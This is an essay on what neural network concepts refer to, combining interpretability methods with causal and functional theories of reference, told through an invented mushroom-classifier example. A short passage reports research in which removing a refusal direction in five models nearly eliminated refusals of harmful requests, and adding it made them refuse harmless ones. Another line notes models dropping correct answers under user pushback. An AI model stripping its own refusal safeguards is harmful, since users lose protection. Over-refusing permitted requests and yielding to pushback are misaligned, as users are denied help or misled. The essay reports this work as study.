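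With both tools, the researcher has to choose the concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder, the tool that Movva and colleagues used to compare chatbots' responses, finds candidates without this guidance. It learns a large stock of directions d₁, d₂ and so on, each of length 1, and rebuilds every activation h from a few of them. Training minimises

‖h − (f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …)‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …),

where f₁, f₂ and so on are the strengths of the features and are never negative. The squared term penalises inaccurate rebuilding, and the term with λ penalises the use of many features. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate a feature and give it a name.

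The penalty on active features can distort them. In *A is for Absorption* (2024), Chanin and colleagues looked for features that stood for a word's first letter and found a distortion they called feature absorption. A feature that seemed to mean "begins with S" was inactive for the word "short" because a feature specific to "short" also represented the word's first letter.

A small calculation shows why training encourages it. Suppose a language model represents "begins with S" by a direction a and "is the word 'short'" by a direction b at right angles to a, both of length 1. The activation for "short" is then a + b. An autoencoder with the features a and b must activate both at strength 1 to rebuild "short", which adds 2λ to the loss. If it replaces b with the direction halfway between a and b, it can rebuild "short" from this one feature at strength √2, which adds about 1.41λ. The new autoencoder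 has a lower loss, but its feature for "begins with S" no longer activates on "short", though it still activates on other words that begin with S.

"Begins with S, except for 'short'" resembles quus, since it matches a natural rule apart from an arbitrary exception. Here the exception comes from the autoencoder, and a researcher who overlooked this would credit the language model with a strange concept it may not have.

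### Copying activations between runs

Researchers change a network's activations to find out what the network does with them. In an interchange intervention, they run the network on one input and save the activations at some location. They then run it on another input, replace the activations at that location with the saved ones, and let the computation continue. If the network follows a proposed rule, the rule should predict the new output.

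Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. The proposed rule C first computes the sum S = x + y and then adds z. The researchers suspect that activations at a location L in the network N carry this sum. If a and a′ are two inputs, the test is whether

C[S ← a′](a) = N[L ← a′](a).

The left side is the rule's answer for a when S takes the value it has for a′. The right side is the network's output for a when the activations at L come from its run on a′. For example, if a is (1, 2, 3) and a′ is (4, 5, 6), copying the sum 4 + 5 into the run on a should change the output from 6 to 4 + 5 + 3 = 12.

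One successful copy is weak evidence. In this example the output would also be 12 if the location carried y + z or x + z, because each number in the second input is larger by 3. Copying from (4, 7, 9) instead would give a different output for each of the three possibilities.

| Input that supplies the activations | Output if L carries x + y | Output if L carries y + z | Output if L carries x + z |
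|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 5, 6) | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| (4, 7, 9) | 14 | 17 | 15 |

Geiger and colleagues therefore require the equation to hold for every pair of inputs. With digits from 0 to 9, there are 1,000 inputs and a million pairs, few enough for a computer to check all of them. For larger networks, researchers test a sample and report the interchange intervention accuracy, which *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) defines as the proportion of interventions for which the rule and the network give the same output.

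A network may also spread one quantity over many units, each of which helps represent several other quantities. The method in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) therefore searches for a rotation of the activations that gives each quantity its own set of coordinates. Researchers then copy only the coordinates for the quantity they are studying and rotate the result back.

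### Othello and clock arithmetic

An experiment with the board game Othello found evidence that a language model represented the board, which its moves alone could not have shown. Players place black and white discs on a board and turn over their opponent's. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a small language model on lists of moves such as "E3", without giving it the rules or a picture of the board, and it learned to predict legal moves. They used probes to work out from its activations which squares held black or white discs. When they edited the activations as though a disc had changed, the predicted moves changed to match the edited board.

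Linear probes had failed to find the colours, and Li and colleagues had needed more complicated ones. Neel Nanda and colleagues then found that linear probes succeeded if they looked for "mine" and "yours", where "mine" means that the disc belongs to the player about to move. To see why this matters, let m be +1 for a disc that is mine and −1 for one that is yours, and let t be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. A disc is black when

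m × t = +1.

A linear probe can add multiples of m and t but cannot multiply m by t, so it can read off m without being able to recover the colour.

A player could find exactly the same legal moves by thinking in terms of black and white, so that reading fits every verdict. Inspecting the activations excluded it. The direction cannot simply stand for black discs, because its value for an unchanged disc reverses when the turn passes to the other player. Grzankowski compares this to research on whether a toad's brain represents flies, shadows or nutritious things, where better experiments have narrowed the options. He leaves open what the Othello model's states refer to, since the model never had contact with a physical board and its states might refer to an abstract one.

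Research on modular addition suggests that internal differences do not always matter to reference. Modular addition is the arithmetic of clocks, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong and colleagues found that networks trained on it could learn two different algorithms, both of which place the numbers around a circle. On a twelve-hour dial, 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150 degrees. The clock algorithm adds these angles to get 420 degrees, which is the same position as 60 degrees, or two o'clock.

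The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers, which lies on a line through the centre at 210 degrees. Doubling that angle also gives 420. The midpoint's distance from the centre depends on how far apart the numbers are. When they are opposite each other, as 9 and 3 are, the midpoint is the centre and has no direction. The networks can compensate by using several circles, on which the numbers appear in different orders.

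A clock network and a pizza network that give the right answer for every possible pair of numbers compute the same function. It would be odd to say that their outputs refer to different sums because the networks reached them differently. The mortgage models also agreed on every actual case, but a possible applicant could have had one of the properties they used without the other. Internal differences presumably matter to a theory of reference only when they affect which property a state tracks.

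### Naming a concept by its examples

Even when researchers have found a state that affects the output, they usually decide what to call it by looking at examples. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, argues that this is not enough to determine what the state means. One method he discusses compares the part of a picture that most activates a unit with the objects that another program has marked. In a network trained to recognise scenes such as airfields and hangars, this method found a unit that seemed to detect aeroplanes. Räz points out that the network may instead have been detecting a shiny tube with horizontal bars.

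The program that marks the objects also has a limited list of names. If the list contains no name for shiny tubes, "aeroplane" may be the best match available and still be wrong. Concept activation vectors avoid a fixed list because users can choose any pictures, but pictures of aeroplanes are also pictures of shiny tubes. Räz thinks researchers could reduce the problem by combining several methods and using artificial pictures, in which they could vary the tube and the aeroplane separately.

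Bolukbasi and colleagues had already shown in 2021 that examples can mislead. They studied BERT, a language model then in wide use, by looking at the sentences that most activated a given neuron. In one collection of texts, the top sentences might all seem to share a theme, but in another collection, the same neuron's top sentences had a different theme. Each collection contains only a small part of what people write, so, as with the mushroom photographs, the pattern a researcher notices may owe as much to the collection as to the neuron.

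### Several explanations that pass the same tests

Interchange interventions are a stricter test of a proposed rule than examples are, but more than one rule can pass. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network to compute "A or B, but not both". The network had only two hidden layers of three units each, which made it small enough for the researchers to examine every circuit, meaning every part of the network that could do the task on its own.

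A machine could compute the rule "A or B, but not both" in several ways. It might work out "A or B" and "A and B", then check whether only the first is true. It might instead work out "A without B" and "B without A", then check whether either is true. The two methods use different intermediate concepts but give the same answers.

Activations can fit more than one description because they are numbers, and somebody has to decide which numbers count as "true". Suppose a hidden unit adds two inputs, A and B, so that it is 0 when neither is true, 1 when one is, and 2 when both are. The unit computes "A or B" if we count anything above 0.5 as true, and "A and B" if we set the threshold at 1.5.

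Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly. Each had about 536 consistent interpretations on average, more than 45,000 in all. They also tested two complete algorithms with interchange interventions. Both passed every test, and the researchers could locate them in the network in 159 ways.

Enlarging the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to about four tasks. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that these are toy networks and that language models might differ, but they think anyone who expects the problem of multiple interpretations to disappear at larger scales has to show why it would.

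The test becomes weaker still if researchers may transform the activations however they like before they copy them. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the transformation can be arbitrarily complex, then for any network that solves a task and any algorithm for that task, some transformation makes the network appear to implement the algorithm. Their proof assumes, among other things, that every layer preserves all the information in the input and that the network has enough units to match the steps of the algorithm.

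They tested language models of several sizes on sentences like the one about John and Mary. With a sufficiently complex learned map, interchange accuracy was essentially perfect even for models with random parameters, which had learned nothing and could not do the task. The accuracy evidently came from the map, not the models. Baker and colleagues similarly point out that a complicated enough decoder could recover an object's identity from the retina, although most of the processing that recognises the object comes later.

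A complex alignment map can reinterpret activations so that an unlikely rule fits every result, just as quus fits all of a person's past sums.

### Restricting the explanations

The natural reply is to allow only simple maps. If maps can only rotate the activations, Sutter and colleagues' result no longer applies, and the test again separates trained networks from untrained ones. In their largest language model, linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only after training, when the model could do the task. But restricting the maps this way assumes that networks store information linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that networks sometimes don't, and they see no principled way to decide how complex a map can be.

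It could also help to assume that many units do similar jobs. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) proves that when a system's connections have a suitably simple structure of this kind (a low-rank structure), an existing algorithm can identify a higher-level causal model without anyone proposing one first. For such systems, the proof answers Méloux and colleagues. The tests mainly used simulated systems with a known answer. They also included a network that does arithmetic, but the paper examines that result only qualitatively.

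Researchers can also require more than a high interchange score. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation should account for all of a network's states and justify any omissions. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) similarly treats agreement under interventions as necessary for a good interpretation, but aims to supplement it with further theory. Simplicity alone does not single out one explanation. It left several candidates in Méloux and colleagues' experiments, and they doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation.

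For some purposes it may not matter that several explanations survive. Méloux and colleagues consider the view that an explanation is good enough if it helps people to predict and control the network. Answering a question about reference may also take less than a full explanation. If a thousand circuits can reproduce the mushroom classifier's verdicts, and all of them depend on cap colour and none on the gills, the researcher can conclude that cap colour matters without choosing among them. Having several surviving explanations is a problem for reference only when they differ about which property a state tracks.

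### How many interventions a claim needs

Recent work has made it clearer which claims a finite number of interventions can support. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, consider a researcher who wants to assert a claim about a network's workings and accepts a probability of at most α of asserting it falsely. Let D* be the information that an average trial provides, under the best choice of trials, for telling this network from the most similar one for which the claim is false. A procedure that is sure to reach the conclusion eventually must then use, on average, at least

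ln(1/α) / D*

trials. With α at 5% the numerator is about 3, so if D* is 0.01 the researcher needs at least 300 trials. If D* is zero, because some network that falsifies the claim would give exactly the same results, no number of trials is enough.

He and colleagues tested the theory on claims about how many components carry a piece of information. They trained 30 small networks to track whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones. All 30 were perfectly accurate, so accuracy could not be used to tell how many units each network needed to carry the answer. By a 90% standard for interchange success, ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four.

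They then examined seven language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. Before each test they recorded a claim, such as that at most three attention heads were enough to carry the answer, and predicted how many interventions it would take to establish it. They established 220 of the 223 claims, and the number of interventions was within the predicted range for 89% of these. The common practice of estimating a success rate from a fixed batch was much less reliable. With 100 prompts, claims that were false by half a percentage point passed 38% of the time.

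These results show that claims about mechanisms can be precise enough to test. They don't remove the ambiguity that Méloux and colleagues found, because showing that one small set of heads is enough doesn't rule out other sets that are also enough. The claims are also about where a network carries an answer that the experimenters have already described. To show that three heads carry the name of a capital city, He and colleagues needed to know what counted as the right name.

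One of their experiments leaves open what a state represents. Earlier research had suggested that a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses a request. In five models, He and colleagues removed such a direction, and refusals of harmful requests fell from between 65% and 91% to at most 1.4%. Adding a direction made the models refuse at least 94.5% of harmless requests. The direction might represent harmfulness, with the models refusing whatever they represent as harmful, or it might represent a decision to refuse. Both descriptions predict the results. A researcher could try to separate them by adding the direction and asking the model only whether a request is harmful. If it called harmless requests harmful, that would favour the first description, provided that its answer was not just another way of refusing.

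### What lies outside the network

We may know that a state affects behaviour and still not know what it represents. Baker and colleagues illustrate this with frogs, which reportedly snap at cardboard cut-outs that share only a worm's general shape and movement. This suggests which features the frog's brain uses to detect prey, and neuroscientists know which part of the brain is responsible. But researchers still disagree about whether activity in that part represents worms, food or small moving objects.

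For the mushroom classifier, the corresponding discovery would be a group of units that responds to red, warty caps and produces the label "poisonous". This would be excellent evidence about how the classifier sorts photographs. But we would expect to find the same units whether its concept referred to mushrooms with such caps or to toxic mushrooms, with the cap serving only as a sign of toxicity. Intervening on the units would give the same result in both cases.

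Suppose a second company wants to find red, warty mushrooms for a picture book and doesn't care whether they are toxic. By chance it uses the same photographs as the first company and labels the same ones "yes". If it also starts with the same network and trains it in exactly the same way, it will end up with the same parameters. Every probe, autoencoder and interchange intervention will give identical results for both classifiers. Someone who thinks that internal structure alone fixes reference has to say that the two classifiers have the same concept, even though the first company will count the verdict on the deadly white mushroom as a dangerous error and the second will count it as correct.

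## How training history could fix the referent

The two companies' classifiers have the same parameters but different training histories. The first company's annotators wrote "poisonous" because a field guide listed the species as toxic, while the second company's wrote "yes" because they saw a red, warty cap. Under two kinds of theory, such facts about history fix reference. According to causal theories, a term refers to whatever people first introduced it to name. According to functional theories, a state refers to whatever natural selection, learning or training equipped it to track.

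### From baptism to training data

Saul Kripke set out the causal theory in the lectures published as *Naming and Necessity*. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) divide his account into three steps. First, somebody introduces a name, as parents do for a baby. Other people then pick up the name and pass it on, each intending to use it for whatever the previous speaker used it for. Finally, later speakers refer to the original person because they are part of this chain. Someone who overheard the name "Richard Feynman" can refer to Feynman even if she knows only that he is a famous physicist. But someone who borrows the name "Napoleon" for his pet aardvark starts a new chain, because he doesn't intend to keep the old reference.

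The account also covers words for kinds, such as "zebra". A speaker may be wrong about almost everything about zebras and still refer to them. If the account is right, a model's failure to state its rule doesn't prevent its concepts from referring, because speakers don't need to state a rule either.

Cappelen and Dever apply the theory to SmartCredit, an invented system that reads a bank customer's financial and social media records and labels her "high risk" or "low risk". They ask why the label "high risk" refers to the property of being high risk. Kripke's steps don't fit directly, because nobody pointed to the property in front of the network and the network has no intention of using the words as its programmers do. Cappelen and Dever regard pointing and intending as peculiarities of how humans establish reference, and look for something in SmartCredit's history that plays the same part.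 They propose that its training anchored the output to high risk. People labelled old cases, a scoring function compared the network's outputs with the labels, and an algorithm adjusted the weights to improve the score.

The proposal assumes that SmartCredit detects high risk and then looks for the history that made it do so. In a review of *Making AI Intelligible*, Mahant describes the book as building on the premise that outputs like SmartCredit's have the contents they seem to have. This kind of argument can explain how a label came to refer to high risk, but it can't rule out that the label refers to something that usually accompanies high risk.

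A theory on which training history fixes the referent has to specify which part of the training does so. Cappelen and Dever imagine a programmer, Pat, who labels past borrowers "high risk" if they defaulted, but mistakenly gives the same label to three people, A, B and C, who repaid their loans. If the network's concept refers to whatever the borrowers with that label have in common, it refers to people who are high risk or are A, B or C. If it refers to the property Pat meant to mark, it refers to being high risk, and the three labels are errors.

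Every mushroom labelled "poisonous" in the photographs is toxic and has a red, warty cap, so the first version of the theory does not determine which property the concept refers to. Under the second version, the concept refers to toxicity in the first company's case and to red, warty caps in the picture-book company's.

The scoring function may matter too. Suppose SmartCredit, which outputs probabilities, lowers its probability of "high risk" from 0.01 to 0.001 for a borrower who really is high risk. The Brier score, a common measure that adds up the squared errors, rises from 1.960 to 1.996, or less than 2%. Log-loss, which is minus the logarithm (here base 10) of the probability given to the correct label, rises from 2 to 3, or 50%. Training on log-loss therefore pushes a network harder to avoid confident mistakes.

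Cappelen and Dever suppose that SmartCredit makes many such mistakes about bitcoin speculators. If its concept refers to the simplest property that gives a good score, the Brier version might pick out high risk, and the log-loss version "bitcoin speculator, or high risk and not a speculator". (They would choose between the versions by asking which gives people who use the system more knowledge.)

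For the mushroom classifier, toxicity and the red, warty look both score perfectly under either measure, so we would have to choose between them by simplicity. But Li and colleagues' bracket networks suggest that which rule is simpler may depend on the network.

### Whether reference survives retraining

On Kripke's account, a name keeps its reference as it passes from one speaker to the next. Engineers pass networks on in more ways than people pass on names. Cappelen and Dever imagine a network in Oslo that learned from photographs of ducks. If somebody emails it to Austin, a causal theorist can reasonably treat the copy as part of the same chain. A program might instead take a network that recognises Pacific black ducks and adjust its weights, using a written description of an eider's colouring, until it recognises eiders. This case is less clear, because the network has never processed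 a photograph labelled "eider".

A network may also keep changing after its training. In another of their examples, a cancer detector continues to adjust its categories as it processes new cases, until its outputs conflict with many of its original labels. Doctors might find that it now detects cancer better than they do and that the labels were wrong. They might instead find that "cancer" was a confused category and that the program now detects a medically better one. Or its category might have drifted to a useless mixture of blood features. Cappelen and Dever do not think a simple application of Kripke's theory can settle whether these adjustments preserve reference, and so whether the outputs are still about cancer.

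According to the theory, the first company's engineers correct a mistake when they retrain the mushroom classifier on deadly white mushrooms, provided that the original labels anchored the concept to toxicity and the new labels come from the same field guide. The concept referred to toxic mushrooms before and after the retraining, although the classifier's outputs changed.

Changing the scoring rule may change what a network's concept refers to, even if the labels stay the same. Suppose a bank trains a network to spot loans that borrowers will fail to repay, then starts scoring it by how much money its mistakes lose. The network may make more mistakes about who will default but fewer expensive ones. Cappelen and Dever suggest that it may have become a detector of costly defaults, in which case the extra mistakes would not count as mistakes.

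Reference can also shift gradually. The philosopher Gareth Evans imagined a youth nicknamed Turnip who leaves his village. Years later a stranger arrives, and the villagers take him for Turnip. At first the name still refers to the youth, and what they say about the stranger is false. But once most of what they associate with the name comes from the stranger, it refers to him. If the picture-book company bought the toxicity classifier and retrained it for years on the company's own labels, the concept might similarly come to refer to red, warty caps. This could happen even if the parameters hardly changed because they already fitted the new labels. Cappelen and Dever suspect that many questions about reference in such systems have no answer yet, and that the answers will depend on how people decide to talk about the systems.

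### What a state is for

Functional theories of content, known as teleosemantics, compare representations to organs. A heart has the function of pumping blood because natural selection preserved hearts for doing so, and a heart that stops pumping fails at its function. Landau and Keren summarise the theories of Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske as holding that a state represents what it has the function of indicating or helping the system respond to. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) gives the example of brain cells that evolved to detect edges. A cell misrepresents the scene if it fires when there is no edge. This offers a way round the disjunction problem, since what counts as a mistake depends on the state's past function, not on everything that now triggers it.

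Nicholas Shea extended the idea beyond evolution. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, describes three processes that Shea thinks can give a disposition a function: natural selection, contributing to the survival of an individual organism or system, and learning from feedback. Learning from feedback most obviously fits machine learning. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) treats training as a form of artificial selection, in which the function of a configuration of weights depends on its role in reducing the loss, a measure of how far the outputs are from the targets.

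We can follow this process in the mushroom classifier. For one photograph, let y be 1 if the label is "poisonous" and 0 if it isn't, and let p be the probability that the classifier assigns to "poisonous". A common loss function is

L = −y ln p − (1 − y) ln(1 − p),

which is smallest when p equals y. Suppose one unit in the last hidden layer has an activation h of 1 when the photograph shows a red, warty cap and 0 when it doesn't, and that a weight w connects this unit to the score for "poisonous". Gradient descent repeatedly changes each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. If the classifier uses the standard logistic function to convert its score into a probability, the new value of this weight is

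w − η(p − y)h,

where η is a small constant. If a photograph labelled "poisonous" shows a red, warty cap, p is 0.6 and η is 0.1, the weight rises by 0.04. A photograph without such a cap leaves it unchanged. Over many photographs the weight grows, and the unit comes to control the output.

The functional account implies that the unit acquired its role because of what it did for the classifier during training, and that the classifier makes a mistake when the unit fails in that role. But the formula has no term for toxicity. It contains h, which depends on the photograph, and y, which depends on the label. Toxicity affected the training only because annotators looked species up in a guide before choosing the labels.

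### Breaking the tie between toxicity and red caps

Teleosemantic theories face the same problem with animals. A frog snaps at small, dark, flying things, which are nearly all flies. Fodor objected that if the two groups coincide exactly, natural selection favoured catching small, dark, flying things just as much as catching flies. Shea answers that the habit lasted because what the frogs swallowed was nutritious, not because it was small and dark. On this view, a frog makes a mistake when it swallows a dark speck that isn't food.

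This seems to favour toxicity over red caps, since toxicity explains why the annotators labelled the mushrooms as they did. But food benefited the frog directly, whereas the classifier's loss fell whenever its output matched the label. If an annotator had written "poisonous" under a harmless red mushroom, gradient descent would still have strengthened the connection from the red-cap unit. The training therefore rewarded agreement with the annotators, which suggests that the concept refers to mushrooms they would call poisonous. Someone who thinks it refers to toxicity can reply that the annotators called those mushrooms poisonous because they were toxic, but she then needs a reason to trace the explanation back to toxicity instead of stopping at the label.

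Cappelen and Dever illustrate the difficulty with an example from the philosopher Peter Hanks. Trainers teach wasps to find explosives by lacing TNT with sugar, so the wasps learn to fly towards the smell of TNT. The wasps' history includes both the trainers' aim of finding explosives and the sugar that reinforced the behaviour, and Cappelen and Dever think nothing settles exactly what a wasp judges when it flies towards the smell.

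We can compare the possible tie-breakers by adding a third company. Like the first, it wants to detect toxic mushrooms, but its annotator soon notices that every poisonous species so far has had a red, warty cap. He puts the guide away and labels the rest by their caps. All three companies end up with the same labels, and we again suppose their training is otherwise identical.

| Company | What the annotators checked | What the designers wanted to detect | What lowered the loss |
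|---|---|---|---|
| First | toxicity, in the guide | toxicity | matching the labels |
| Picture book | the cap | the cap | matching the labels |
| Third | mostly the cap | toxicity | matching the labels |

At every training step, the same features of the same photographs lowered the loss by the same amount for each company. A theory that gives their classifiers different concepts therefore has to appeal to something that happened before the labels reached the algorithm.

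The designers' purpose gives the answer that each company would give, but it can make reference too easy. If the first company's computer had shuffled the labels before training, the designers would still have wanted to detect toxic mushrooms, but nothing in the training would have connected the network to toxicity. At most, purpose can determine which property is the referent among those the training could have led the network to track. Purposes also conflict. Besides the designers' intentions, Cappelen and Dever consider what helps the system itself survive, and the goals of the people and the system taken together.

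Appealing to the source of the labels works better in the shuffled case, because shuffled labels have no consistent connection with toxicity. But it is ambiguous for the third company, whose annotator looked at caps but wrote "poisonous" because he thought the mushrooms were toxic. If what he meant matters more than what he checked, the classifier's concept inherits its reference from his word. This would be circular for Coelho Mollo and Millière, who want to explain how states come to have meaning without assuming states that already have it. It is not circular if we only want to know what fixes the classifier's reference and take the annotator's for granted.

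Another of Cappelen and Dever's examples counts against identifying the referent with anybody's goal. A bank asks a financial adviser to approve whichever loans will improve its finances, and he does so successfully. If the bank asks what he looks for in an application, "loans that will improve your finances" isn't a satisfying answer. He must be looking for some other property, and the bank's goal explains why he looks for it. Similarly, toxicity might be why the first company trained a detector of red, warty caps, but not what the detector's concept refers to. A defender of functional theories can reply that the adviser has separate thoughts about his goal and his method, while the classifier has a single state for both. The defender would need the same reply for the frog, whose brain presumably responds to size and movement and not to nutrition as such.

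I therefore cannot get a unique answer from the training alone, but the source of the labels seems the strongest tie-breaker, because it helped produce the parameters and distinguishes the first company from the picture-book company.

 

### Identical weights without a history

In 1987, Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and by chance assembling an exact duplicate of a human. This duplicate, Swampman, has no evolutionary past and has never learned anything, so according to the classical functional theories his inner states represent nothing.

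Suppose a faulty disk fills a file with random numbers that happen to match the parameters of the first company's trained network. This is extremely unlikely, but a theory of reference should still cover it. The chance network would match the trained one in every verdict, activation and response to intervention, just as the two companies' classifiers match each other.

Both networks label the deadly white mushroom "not poisonous". This is a mistake for the first network if training tied its concept to toxicity, but not for the chance network, because nothing has given its output a referent. On a historical account, then, all of a network's actual and hypothetical verdicts, even combined with every fact about its internal structure, do not fix what its concepts refer to.

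Many people find this hard to accept, because somebody could swap the two files without anyone noticing, and a forager would be in the same danger with either. One reply is that history matters in other cases where it leaves no trace. For example, a perfect copy of a banknote is still a forgery. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, recalls Putnam's example of an ant whose trail in the sand happens to spell out a sentence about Nero, though the ant has not said anything about him.

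The comparison is less convincing for Swampman himself, who would talk and act exactly like the person he duplicates. It is odd to say that he has no thoughts when his thoughts seem to explain what he does. This worry is weaker for the mushroom classifier, because its activations and the pixels in a photograph explain every label it gives, whether or not its concept refers to anything.

Shea accepts that Swampman's states have no settled content at first. According to Landau and Keren, he thinks they can acquire it once Swampman interacts with his surroundings, learns from feedback and develops stable patterns of success and failure. The chance network could acquire a referent in the same way if the company retrained it on foragers' reports of illness.

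The chance network might not even need retraining. Suppose the company tests it against the field guide and keeps it only because it does well. Its dispositions then persist because they succeeded, which resembles the second of Shea's three processes. If that is enough, the network's concept could come to refer to something while its parameters and verdicts stayed the same. Defenders of the theory would have to say how much testing this takes. And if the company tested the network only on the original photographs, toxicity and red caps would again be equally good candidates for the referent.

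### Which part of a language model's history counts

Developers first pre-train most language models to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. They then fine-tune many of these models, for example by rewarding answers that people prefer. The two stages may supply different functions.

Williams argues that pre-training stabilises a disposition to produce probable text. Suppose Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but hardly anybody has heard the news. A model that still answers "Warsaw" has failed if its task is to name the capital, but succeeded if its task is to predict what people write. Pre-training rewards predicting what people write, since predicting a false continuation lowers the loss if the text contains it. Grindrod adds that a model could learn to predict an elaborate artificial language whose words referred to nothing. He concludes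 that pre-training alone does not give a model the kind of function that teleosemantic theories of mental content require.

Fine-tuning looks more promising because people can reward an answer for being true. According to Grindrod, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that this can give a model a function that concerns the world and not just text. They make similar suggestions about examples in a prompt, which can set a standard of correctness for a task, and about games whose rules a model has inferred from records of play.

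The size of a training stage is a poor guide to its importance for reference, just as a baptism takes a few minutes but can fix what a name refers to for centuries. This weakens one of Grindrod's reasons for doubting that fine-tuning could make the difference between having reference and lacking it, namely that it is a relatively marginal procedure. Grindrod's other reason is that models such as GPT-3 already produced impressive text without it. A more serious difficulty for fine-tuning is that people can reward only what seems true to them. Where the truth and the raters' opinion coincide, feedback leaves the same kind of tie as the mushroom labels did.

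The causal theory gives pre-training a larger role, because the text already contains words that refer. Koch uses the theory in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* to argue that language models can refer with names. Green calls this strategy needlessly controversial in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, while Koch (2025) defends it for names and words for kinds in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*. Kripke's requirement that each speaker intend to preserve the reference is an obvious obstacle. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that a model's uses of names belong to human chains of communication, and instead derives their meaning from the intentions behind the model's design.

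Grindrod looks for theories of reference that don't depend on the speaker's intention. Evans distinguished producers of a naming practice, who can deal with the named thing directly, from consumers, who rely on information that producers have passed on. Everyone alive today, for example, is a consumer of the name "Aristotle". Grindrod suggests that language models are consumers of all the names they use. Evans still required speakers to intend to take part in the practice, so Grindrod has to modify Evans's account.

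Grindrod also draws on Millikan's theory of language, which differs from the theories of mental content that he thinks pre-trained models fail to satisfy. In her view, people keep reproducing a word because it does something useful for speakers and hearers, and this history gives each new use its meaning. A language model reproduces words because of patterns in that history. Grindrod thinks this distinguishes it from the ant, and from a simple program that chooses each word based only on the previous one.

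Deployment adds little to either kind of history if the parameters stay fixed and nobody acts on the results. It can matter if developers train the model further on conversations, or keep one model and withdraw another because the first gave better answers. Landau and Keren also question whether it makes sense to ask what a state represents apart from any task. The relevant stage may therefore differ between states, depending on which stage gave each state its role and which parts of the model use it.

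Pre-training is the best candidate for what fixes the reference of the word "poisonous" in a language model's answers, since it connects the model's use of the word with that of the people who wrote about poisons. If this connection is enough for reference, a model that calls a deadly white mushroom harmless is wrong about toxicity, even if it would give the same answer every time. An internal state that helps produce the answer may need a separate history of feedback before it refers to toxicity too.

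## How users, interpreters and natural kinds could fix the referent

What a speaker's word refers to depends on people who use it now as well as on those who used it before her. The philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out that most English speakers cannot tell an elm from a beech, and may have the same beliefs about both. Yet if one of them points to an elm and says "This is a beech", her statement is false. Her word refers to beeches partly because she uses it for whatever tree the experts call a beech. A few people learn to recognise the trees and everybody else can still talk about them, an arrangement Putnam called the division of linguistic labour.

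### The patient who was wrong about arthritis

Tyler Burge extended the point from words to thoughts in *Individualism and the Mental* (1979). Burge imagines a man who has had arthritis for years and knows a good deal about it. One day his thigh hurts, and he tells his doctor that the arthritis has spread there. The doctor replies that arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, so nobody can have it in the thigh. The man accepts this and asks what else could be wrong. Burge concludes that the man had the concept of arthritis all along and held a false belief about it.

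Burge then imagines the same man, with the same physical history, in a community whose doctors also use "arthritis" for some ailments of the thigh. His belief there is not about arthritis, and it may well be true. Nothing inside the man has changed, so the difference must come from how other people use the word.

Burge counts the man as mistaken even though he was firmly disposed to apply "arthritis" to his thigh. Deference can therefore overrule a speaker's stable verdict, because it supplies a standard that his own verdicts do not set. The man withdrew his claim, when he could have told the doctor that he was right in his own sense of the word. This counts against the objection that he had a private concept, which covered thighs as well as joints, and was wrong only about the English word.

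This reply relies on the man's willingness to accept correction. In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever (2024) conclude from such cases that external facts fix what our words mean partly because we are disposed to defer to experts. If we ignored experts, the argument from deference would fail.

Unlike the mushroom classifier, a language model can respond to a correction, but it may abandon a correct answer just as readily when a user says that her six-year-old disagrees as when she says that mycologists do. A model treats mycologists as authorities only if it gives their disagreement more weight than the child's. A researcher could test this by varying who contradicts the model and whether they are right.

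### Whether a language model's words refer

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine a student called Luke who knows of the mathematician Peano only from one sentence, which falsely credits Peano with Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the claim in a text message, he says something false about Peano, although his only substantial belief about "Peano" fits Gödel. Luke can refer to Peano because he has joined a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano.

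A language model might learn the name from the same sentence. Sceptics say its words cannot refer because it receives only strings of symbols and has never met a mathematician or tasted an apple. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that the strings have histories that connect them to people and apples, whether or not the model can trace those histories. They think the important question is whether a model belongs to the linguistic community, which they do not claim to have settled.

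Membership might require a speaker to draw the usual inferences, for example from "This is an elm" to "This is a tree". That is unlikely to exclude language models, which learn connections between words. Membership might also require an intention. Requiring the speaker to intend to refer to whatever fits her beliefs is too strong, because Luke would then be referring to Gödel. A weaker requirement is that she implicitly intends to use the word as her community does. We credit children with this intention before they can say anything about reference. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models have it.

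Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that interpreters don't fix the referent. Suppose Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and understands her sentence as a true statement about it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said was false, which suggests that her intention helped to determine what her word meant.

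Sita need not be able to state this intention. On their account, she has two concepts that go with the word "bat", and her implicit intention is simply that one of them leads her to speak. They argue that a language model encodes "bat" as the same list of numbers whichever kind of bat the text is about, and that it is trained only to predict the next token. It therefore has nothing that could do what Sita's two concepts do.

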